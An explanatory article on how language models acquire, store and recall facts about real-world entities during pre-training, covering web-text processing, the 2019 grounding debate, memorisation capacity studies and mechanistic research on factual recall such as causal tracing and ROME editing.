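# Pre-training on web text and the grounding of model outputs in real-world entities

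## What training on raw web text leaves out

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of words that people wrote, most of them on web pages. Those words are about particular people, places, companies and events, but the pages seldom specify which ones in a form that survives into the training data, and the model gets no separate list of them. *Grounding* is the usual word for the connection between a model's text and the things in the world it describes. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much grounding pre-training can provide.

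### From web page to prediction

Most developers who publish their methods start from Common Crawl, a public archive of hundreds of billions of web pages. They extract plain text from each page's HTML, then remove spam and duplicates. The best-documented recent case is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a process that began with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. The developers drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from this pool and some smaller sources. Web pages supplied 76 percent of the mix, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04 percent. Other developers use more text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens.

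A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, either a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Training on tokens is *self-supervised*, which means that nobody labels anything, because the text supplies its own right answers. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then looks up which token the writer actually used and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Over a passage of tokens x₁ to x_N the penalties add up to the loss:

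L = −∑ₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The capital of Jordan is Amman." After "Jordan", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8, then "Amman" 0.25, then the full stop 0.5. The loss on these three tokens is 0.22 + 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.30. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. If the probability of "Amman" rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.61. If the page had falsely said "The capital of Jordan is Petra.", the same process would have raised the probability of "Petra".

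### Three Jordans

Consider three sentences from three different web pages. "Jordan borders Iraq" is about the country, "Jordan plays for Chicago" is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, and "Jordan studies machine learning" is about Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist. What reaches the model is the strings and their surroundings. That is a good deal of information. Over many pages, "borders" turns up near names of countries and "plays for" near names of teams, so a model can learn to continue the three sentences quite differently (whether it thereby forms something like a link to each Jordan is a separate question). A database would hold the same facts in another form:

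| Sentence on the page | Fact as a database could record it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan borders Iraq. | (Jordan [country], shares border with, Iraq) | no end date |
| Jordan plays for Chicago. | (Michael Jordan [athlete], member of team, Chicago Bulls) | 1984–1993, 1995–1998 |
| Jordan studies machine learning. | (Michael I. Jordan [scientist], field of work, machine learning) | no end date |

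The training signal lacks everything that the right-hand columns add. It has no identifiers to distinguish one Jordan from another, and no fixed relation types to show that "plays for" and "is a guard with" state the same fact. Nothing in the wording of the sentence about Chicago shows that it was true in 1996 and is false now. As the Petra example showed, nothing marks a sentence as true either.

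An *entity* is a particular person, place, organisation, work or event, as distinct from its names. A *mention* is a stretch of text that names or describes an entity, such as "Jordan" or "the Bulls guard". An *alias* is one of several names for the same entity, as "the Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan" is for the country Jordan. Different entities can also share a name, and text alone is not enough to determine which entity a name refers to or which names are aliases of each other.

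A *triple* is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Amman, capital of, Jordan). A *knowledge base* stores entities with unique identifiers and facts about them. A *knowledge graph* is a knowledge base that stores those facts as triples, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. In *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, Safavi and Koutra (2021) formally define the triples as members of E × R × E, where E is a set of entities and R is a set of relation types. Their example is Wikidata, the public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. *Parametric knowledge*, by contrast, is the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone.

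Text also leaves out much of what everyone knows, because people rarely write it down, and better identifiers would not close this gap. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, point out that a model will easily associate "Barack Obama" with "U.S. President" but has few chances to learn from text that he is a human being, a fact that knowledge bases routinely record. They add that text offers little information about rare entities because they are, by definition, rarely mentioned.

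### Links, infoboxes and dates

A web page's HTML contains more than text. When a Wikipedia editor links the word "Jordan" to the article on the country, the link identifies one entity as unambiguously as a database identifier would. An infobox, the panel of facts beside many Wikipedia articles, is close to a list of triples about the article's subject. Converting HTML to plain text removes most of this information, mostly unintentionally.

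Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, traced the decisions behind several large public corpora. The makers of C4, a web corpus used to train many models, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They intended this as a quality filter, but it removed headings and would also remove an infobox line like "Capital: Amman". FineWeb, a newer corpus, was produced with an extraction tool in plain-text mode. The developers of Llama 3, Meta's model family, deliberately removed all Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and links, because they found that it harmed a model trained mainly on web data. At least one large exception was Books3, a collection that made up 12 percent of a corpus called The Pile. It was processed with a converter that by default writes each link's address next to the linked words. Some explicit links therefore did reach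 models, though e-books are an unlikely place to find links to encyclopedia entries. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed Wikipedia's markup formatting too.

Text extraction tools differ in how much of a table they preserve. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three common tools and found that jusText generally deletes tables. Resiliparse separates the cells with white space and sometimes merges columns, while Trafilatura rebuilds the table but can lose the contents of cells. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on mixes in which a fifth of the data came from pages with tables, and tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's output answered 11.9 percent correctly, compared with 3.7 percent for Trafilatura and 1.6 percent for jusText. A model trained without such pages got 1.1 percent.

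*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Resiliparse scored 0.02 and Trafilatura 0.34 on its 0-to-1 measure of how well an extracted table matches the original. The findings probably conflict because this measure depends on intact rows and columns, whereas a model can learn something from the cells' words in roughly the right order. Neither group tested whether models recall fewer facts about an entity when its infobox is gone, so the size of that loss is unknown.

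Dates can also be lost. *CORTEX* (2026) lists four major corpora, C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, as extracting no metadata from web pages, and gives the publication date as its example of metadata. Ma and colleagues had the annotators of their test pages exclude automatic timestamps from the content worth keeping. A date written in a sentence is kept, as in "In 1996 Jordan played for Chicago", but a reader of "Jordan plays for Chicago" needs the page's date to know when that was true.

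### Two meanings of grounding

People use "grounding" in two practical senses that are easy to confuse. One is an *entity link*, an explicit connection from a mention to one identifier in a knowledge base, which Heinzerling and Inui describe as a form of grounding. The other is *evidence grounding*, support for a statement from a document or record that the model was given or found.

You can have either without the other. A model could attach the correct identifier to "Jordan" and go on to write that he spent his career in Boston. It could also repeat a news report accurately, "Jordan has resigned", and leave the reader no way to tell which Jordan that is. (There is an older, philosophical sense as well, the connection of words to perception and experience. A model trained only on text lacks that too, but a database identifier would not provide it.)

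### The complaint of 2019

The criticism that pre-trained models lack grounding in entities dates to two papers from 2019. In *Barack's Wife Hillary*, Logan, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how a language model completed a sentence about Super Mario Land, a game Nintendo published for its Game Boy console. The model, AWD-LSTM, a strong design for its time, gave "PlayStation" a higher probability than "Game Boy", even though its training text contained that exact sentence.

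"Barack's Wife Hillary" (Logan et al., 2019) partly attributes language models' difficulty with facts to standard training corpora, which consist only of text and so don't identify which entities or facts a token refers to. The researchers built their own corpus from WikiText-2, a popular benchmark made of Wikipedia articles. WikiText-2 was extracted through an interface that discards the links between articles, so the researchers recovered them from the HTML. Wikipedia links an entity only where it first occurs in an article, so they used software to find the remaining mentions. They then tied all the mentions to entries in Wikidata, where Super Mario Land, for example, is Q647249.

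Logan and colleagues also tested recall, with unfinished sentences such as "Bob Dylan was born in". AWD-LSTM never ranked a correct word first. The small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on far more text, averaged 15 percent across six kinds of fact. It did well at naming the state a city is in (62 percent) and badly at birthplaces (14 percent), spouses (2 percent) and book authors (0 percent). The test was somewhat harsh because it judged only the first token. GPT-2 continued "The capital of India is" with "the", which counted as a failure but is not a false statement. But GPT-2 also gave Barack Obama's birth month as January, which is false.

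Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* that models trained on unlabelled text "do not contain any explicit grounding to real world entities" and so have difficulty recovering facts. They cited Logan and colleagues for this and added their own test of BERT, a Google model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They turned 90,000 Wikidata facts of 17 kinds into sentences like "Adidas was founded by Adolf Dassler", and blanked out the subject in one copy and the object in another. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked it second would score 0.5. The larger version of BERT scored 0.11, and KnowBert, their version of BERT with two knowledge bases built in, scored 0.31.

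The complaint is that the training data lack explicit links and that, "as a result", models recall facts poorly. The first claim describes the data, and it still fits the corpora of 2025 and 2026. The second is an empirical claim, and a third paper from 2019 put it in doubt.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built a test called LAMA (short for "language model analysis"). It turns known facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks which word the model ranks first. The largest part of it uses some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations. As a rival to BERT they set up a conventional system that extracts triples from sentences. They handed this system sentences that state the very facts in question. In one version it matched names by spelling alone. In the other it had an "oracle" that linked names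 to the right entities, so generously that an extracted triple could count as correct even with the wrong subject. A simple baseline always guessed the commonest answers for each relation. The figures are percentages of facts for which the right word came first:

| Kind of relation | Facts | Commonest answer | Extraction, names matched by spelling | Extraction with oracle links | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
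| One-to-one (capital of) | 937 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| All | 34,039 | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 32.3 |

The extraction system scored 33.8 percent with entity links and 6.1 percent without them. BERT, which had no links, scored within two points of the higher figure. So a model can hold many facts about entities without labels showing which entity a name stands for.

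The number of facts BERT learned is harder to determine. The most striking figure, 74.5 percent, comes from less than 3 percent of the facts tested, and on many-to-many relations BERT barely beat a baseline that guessed common answers. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together. They allowed only single-token answers, which, as Heinzerling and Inui note, allows "France" but excludes "United Kingdom". However, they tried only one hand-written phrasing per relation, and argued that their results were therefore a lower bound on the factual knowledge in the model.

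Safavi and Koutra review later studies with less favorable results. In some, BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when the sentence contained a negation or an irrelevant remark. In others, BERT-type models gave different answers to paraphrases of the same question. Safavi and Koutra observe that researchers reach different conclusions because they set different standards for what a model should "know". The two 2019 tests of BERT differed in this way, since Peters and colleagues asked for subjects as well as objects. Subjects are often harder to fill in, because many people were born in Florence but Dante was born in only one place.

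## How facts about people, places and things get stored during training

During pre-training, a model learns facts through the same weight adjustments as everything else it learns. Training on a single sentence about Jordan's capital makes "Amman" only slightly more probable, so the model learns the fact only if enough such adjustments add up. *Encoding* a fact means storing it in the weights, and *recall* means producing it when asked. How firmly a model encodes a fact depends mostly on the model's size and how often the training text repeats the fact, though varied wording matters more than one might expect.

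### Gains and losses between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how a single exposure to a passage affects a model's factual knowledge. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and resumed the original training, adding passages about invented subjects every 100 steps. These subjects, such as "the fortieth government of Mars", could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. Some passages appeared once, others ten times word for word, and others ten times in different paraphrases. After each step, the researchers recorded the log probability that the model assigned to the correct ending of a test sentence.

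The log probability jumped within a few steps of each exposure, then slid back as training continued on other text. To measure the loss, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that was left after t more steps:

R(t) = (ℓₜ − ℓ₀) / (ℓₚ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ is the log probability before the first exposure, ℓₚ is its peak after the last exposure, and ℓₜ is its value t steps after that peak. R is the fraction of the gain that remains at that point. If the log probability climbs from −8 to −6 and later falls to −7.5, the model has kept a quarter of the gain, so R = 0.25. At R = 0 the gain is gone, so a fact never accumulates if its mentions are further apart than the time R takes to reach 0. Chang and colleagues use this to explain why models do badly on rare facts.

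Word-for-word repetition produced bigger gains than paraphrase but faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the model was at about the same level with either. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. Longer training did not increase the gain per exposure, which was no higher for a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than for one trained on 170 billion. More data therefore probably helps because it repeats more facts more often, not because it makes the model learn more from each exposure.

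### Why the wording has to vary

A model that can finish a sentence from its training text may still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with invented people, because a question about a real person might already be in the training data. They generated 100,000 people with unique names and six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They then wrote biographies from about 50 sentence templates per attribute. In one biography, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and spent her early years in Princeton.

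Researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of a group of people. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a narrower task, using questions and answers about half of those people. The test questions were about the other half, whose biographies were in the original training data but who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions.

| Biographies per person | Correct answers (%) |
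|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five, worded differently, sentences in the same order | 41 |
| Five, worded identically, sentences shuffled | 70 |
| Five, worded differently, sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

The model in the first row had memorised its training text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 percent of the time, but it had stored the facts in a form it could not use to answer questions. Neither a larger model nor more passes over the same text fixed this.

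To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100 percent before any of the attributes had appeared, because the variation had made the model attach the facts to the person's name.

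Two other changes had a similar effect. When only some people had many biographies, accuracy also rose for those who had one, presumably because the model learned from the "celebrities" to attach facts to names. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into pre-training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent with a single biography each. Real web text describes well-known people in thousands of different ways, but someone who appears on one page, copied across several sites, is much closer to the one-biography condition.

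### Co-occurrence in place of a relation

A correct prediction lowers the loss whatever clue the model used to make it. If "Dante" and "Florence" appear together on many pages, a model can lower its loss by making "Florence" more probable in any sentence about Dante. This would correctly complete "Dante was born in", but it would also complete "Dante died in" with "Florence", when he died in Ravenna. Petroni and colleagues had this kind of association in mind when they warned about BERT's scores.

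Allen-Zhu and Li produced such a shortcut deliberately. They grouped the six sentences of each biography into three pairs, always putting the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work. The order of the pairs and the wording still varied. They drew birth dates and birth cities independently, so a person's birth date carried no real information about their birth city. Yet the classifier predicted the birth city much better once the date had appeared. The model had partly learned "the person born on October 2, 1996 comes from Princeton" instead of "Anya comes from Princeton".

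A birth date works as a clue because the data contained 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people, so a date narrows the candidates to one or two. The clue is missing when a question gives only the name. The city of work has the same weakness, since the model could infer it from the employer, which had only one headquarters. Questions about the city of work had the lowest accuracy of the six attributes.

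### From general patterns to individual people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to track the order in which a model learns. They never repeated a biography, and they tested each person's facts in sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person. Learning went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which universities occur and how often. Its loss then stopped falling, at exactly the lowest level possible without knowledge of individuals. The model began to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau.

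The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It seems to occur because the model is still building the internal connections that carry information from a name to the place where the attribute is needed. These connections are its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In one experiment, the researchers imposed a trained model's attention patterns on a new model throughout its training, and the plateau disappeared.

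The model also built the connections sooner when some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, and it then used those connections for everyone. But it learned about the rarest people more slowly, because they appeared less often than they would have in even data. The best results came from training on a small group first and switching to the full population later.

A model can also lose facts it has stored. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped somewhat. The attention patterns barely changed, so the damage was probably in the stored associations.

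### Counting mentions in real text

Researchers can control how often a fact appears in invented biographies. In real training text they have to count how often it appears, which is harder because names are ambiguous. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) were the first to do this at scale, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They ran entity-linking software over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

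They put such questions to several families of models as *closed-book questions*, which a model must answer without documents, search or other tools. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent correctly when there were around ten relevant training documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. Human annotators who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with few documents, which suggests that the model's lower scores on those questions were not due to the questions being harder.

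Kandpal and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then training another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been deleted, but hardly at all on those with few, because the first model could not answer those either.

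The counts of "relevant" documents are rough. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 33 percent of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some. Co-occurrence was still a better measure than the number of documents about either entity alone, which did not predict accuracy when a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

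The *long tail* is the very many entities that each appear rarely in training text. Accuracy on these entities improved slowly as models grew. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to reach human accuracy, though the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy on such questions. Both figures extrapolate far beyond any model that existed, and are best read as a sign of how little accuracy improved with size.

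Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, made the counting much more exact by training their own models on a corpus they had annotated. The corpus is English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens long, with 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. They identified some entities from hyperlinks, used entity-linking software to find more names, and used another program to work out what phrases like "the team" refer to. "Buffalo" in an article about the quarterback Josh Allen can therefore count as a football team in one sentence and a city in another. The models saw only the plain text, but researchers can use the identifiers to look up which training steps mentioned which entity.

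The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity. The models also learned a fact better when the text named its entities outright. The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, correctly answered 7.4 percent of a set of questions mostly about obscure entities, but 66 percent of those whose entities often occur together.

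As in the OLMo experiment, the models learned and forgot facts at the same time. Between checkpoints, they both learned and forgot frequent facts at higher rates than rare ones, with a larger net gain for the frequent ones. The higher rate of forgetting may be partly arithmetic, since a model can only forget what it has learned, but Gottesman and colleagues do not determine the cause. Going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts whose entities appeared together in at least 100 passages, but did little for rarer ones. Larger BLOOM models did recall rare facts better, though over a much wider range of sizes.

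### How many facts fit

A model first encodes the facts that appear most often in its training data, and its size limits how much it can store in total. Researchers measure that total in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A birth city drawn from 200 equally likely cities carries log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and a birth date drawn from 67,200 equally likely dates carries 16. The five independent attributes in the synthetic biographies add up to about 47 bits per person, which excludes the city of work because the employer determines it.

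Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on facts about up to 20 million such people and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to predict as well as it did. The models consistently stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only one bit after 100. Mixing in seven tokens of worthless text for every useful one cut the useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages, as a web address like wikipedia.org might, reduced that factor to 2.

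Later estimates range more widely because they measure different things. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts their method to random labels and finds 0.78. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted how many real-world fact triples a model could complete exactly, at a success rate of at least 95 percent, and found that the number grew in proportion to model size. They extrapolated from models of up to half a billion parameters that holding all of Wikidata, which they put at 15 billion triples, would take 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

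Suppose that an average fact carries 20 bits. At two bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters has room for 2 billion bits, or 100 million facts. That is one for every 150 triples in Wikidata. The other estimates give:

| Estimate | Material memorised | Bits per parameter | 20-bit facts in 1 billion parameters | Parameters for 15 billion such facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 180 million | 83 billion |
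| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 | 100 million | 150 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 | 50 million | 300 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 39 million | 380 billion |
| Lu and colleagues | Wikidata triples | 0.3 (implied) | 15 million | 1 trillion |

The 15 billion figure probably overstates the task, since a database's triple count normally includes labels and source notes. Even so, the largest open models now exceed 1 trillion parameters, which in theory is enough to store that many facts. The tighter limit is how often the training text repeats each fact. If stating a fact takes ten tokens, stating 15 billion facts 1,000 times each takes 150 trillion tokens, seven times the training text of JoyAI-LLM Flash. Web text also repeats some facts far more often than others, which is one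 reason to keep facts outside the weights.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested factual recall in finished models with about 1,300 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of size, which explained 91 percent of the variation. Release date made no detectable difference, whereas on many reasoning tests small new models match large old ones. The fit is close partly because Li discarded questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. That filter seems less likely to hide progress over time, so the finding that newer models store no more facts than older ones of the same size looks fairly solid.

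### Model size against frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Energy", with 8.6 million works in the research catalogue OpenAlex, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. This produced 8,913 references. An automated service checked each one's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against research databases, and another model judged whether it was relevant. The product of the two scores is a quality between 0 and 1, which the researchers modelled as:

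quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P is the number of parameters in billions (the paper does not state the unit, but only billions reproduce its scores), and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All were *dense*, meaning they use every parameter for every token. The fitted values were α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. Size alone explained 42 percent of the variance, and adding topic frequency raised this to 60 percent. Within single families, size and topic frequency together explained 74 to 94 percent.

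For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.35. Making the model ten times as large would raise this to 0.70, while having ten times as many works on the topic would raise it to 0.46. The number of works would have to grow by a factor of 10^(1.48/0.46), or roughly 1,600, to match the effect of a tenfold increase in model size.

The researchers propose that a model has to represent more concepts than it has independent internal dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere with each other. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less interference, while frequent mentions of a concept strengthen its signal. They present this explanation as motivation for the formula, not a derivation.

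Models at the bottom of the curve fill in templates. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave nine political science references, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Near the top, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their rounded coefficients give 33 trillion, so such extrapolations are sensitive to rounding.

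The comparison between size and frequency is uncertain because S measures frequency only indirectly. Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training data, so they counted papers instead of mentions. A topic with ten times as many papers also has many more separate facts, and each may appear hardly more often than a fact in the smaller topic. The slope of 0.46 therefore probably understates the effect of repeating one particular fact. References are also an unusual kind of fact, since they have a rigid format and perhaps make up more than their share of training text. The models also generated their own lists of ten references, so the lists could favor the works they had encoded best.

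The study is observational, and much of the variation has other causes. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, for example, scored 0.32 and 0.05. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but the other four validated it, and it agreed with human reviewers on 94 percent of ratings.

Citation counts are a closer measure of how often individual facts appear in text, since widely cited papers are mentioned more often. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

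## How a model gets from a name to a fact

To answer a closed-book question, a model has to combine the entity the question names with the relation it asks about. Researchers have worked out much of how this happens by interfering with a model's internal computation and measuring how the answer changes. They usually replace the question with an unfinished sentence, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right next word is "Apple".

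### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28. Each layer updates the vector of every token by adding two things to it:

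xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

Here xᵢˡ is the vector of token i after layer l, aᵢˡ is what the layer's attention adds, and mᵢˡ is what its MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the final token into probabilities for the next token.

*Attention* moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from them. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, and in its simplest form it computes

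m = Σⱼ f(uⱼ · x) vⱼ

Neuron j compares the vector x with a pattern uⱼ. The function f turns the result into an activation, which determines how much of another vector, vⱼ, the neuron adds. A neuron whose pattern matches "Beats Music" could therefore add a vector that makes "Apple" more probable.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first position where the whole name is available. In the Beats Music sentence, that token is "Music". The words "is owned by" come later and cannot affect the vector there, so anything the model retrieves about the company at that point has to be useful for many possible continuations.

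### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal tracing*, a method for finding which of these vectors matter. It runs each sentence through the model three times. The first run records all the vectors. The second adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one vector to its recorded value. The increase in the right answer's probability from the second run to the third measures how much the restored vector contributes. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

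Meng and colleagues averaged the results for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector for the subject's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from MLPs, whose contributions at that token restored up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence.

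"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject, and tests this by rewriting facts. Its editing method, ROME, treats one matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table. ROME computes a key k, the pattern of activations that the subject's last token produces, and searches for an output v that makes the model give a new answer, such as Paris as the location of the Space Needle. It then changes W so that Wk = v, while changing its outputs for other keys as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

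Successfully editing a fact in one layer does not show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many appeared to be outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method make their edits. But using ROME to edit layer 6 still achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, and every other layer they tried except the last gave more than 96 percent. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

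These figures are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because when edits succeed nearly everywhere, there is little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

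Their tentative explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then correctly show which vectors carry a fact during recall, but not the best place to change it. If so, editing a model, unlike correcting a row in a database, may leave the old fact in place but outweighed by the new one.

### Three steps of recall

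This puzzle led Geva, Bastings and colleagues to study how a fact travels through the model to the end of the sentence (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023). For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to particular words over several adjacent layers. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent, with the largest drops at later layers. The last token therefore takes in the relation before the facts about the subject.

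To see what those facts were, Geva and colleagues converted the vector of the subject's last token into words, using the same conversion that produces the model's predictions. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, almost half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88 percent when the researchers switched off ten consecutive MLPs early in the stack, but by less than 30 percent when they switched off attention instead. They describe recall as three steps:

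1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector of its last token.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last token of the sentence.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's vector.

In the third step, attention can pick out the answer even when it isn't the most prominent attribute in the subject's vector. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in that vector, but first in what attention added to the last token. Geva and colleagues saw such an extraction in 68 percent of the sentences, so the description is incomplete even for correct answers. They also found part of the knowledge in the attention heads, where a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer in 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J. Compared with Meng and colleagues, they place more of the storage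 in early layers and less in MLPs alone.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that extraction is less selective than the third step suggests. They studied sentences such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and sorted the attention heads by what they attend to. *Subject heads* attend mostly to the name and promote its attributes, including irrelevant ones. *Relation heads* attend to "plays the sport of" and promote sports in general, regardless of the name. *Mixed heads* use both. The model adds the heads' contributions together. Suppose that subject heads add 2 points each to "basketball" and "Chicago", while relation heads add 2 each to "basketball", "tennis" and "football". "Basketball" then has the highest total, 4 points, even though neither kind of head singled it out.

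Subject heads are active even when completing the sentence requires a different kind of attribute. This could be how the word associations described earlier lead a model to place Dante's death in Florence.

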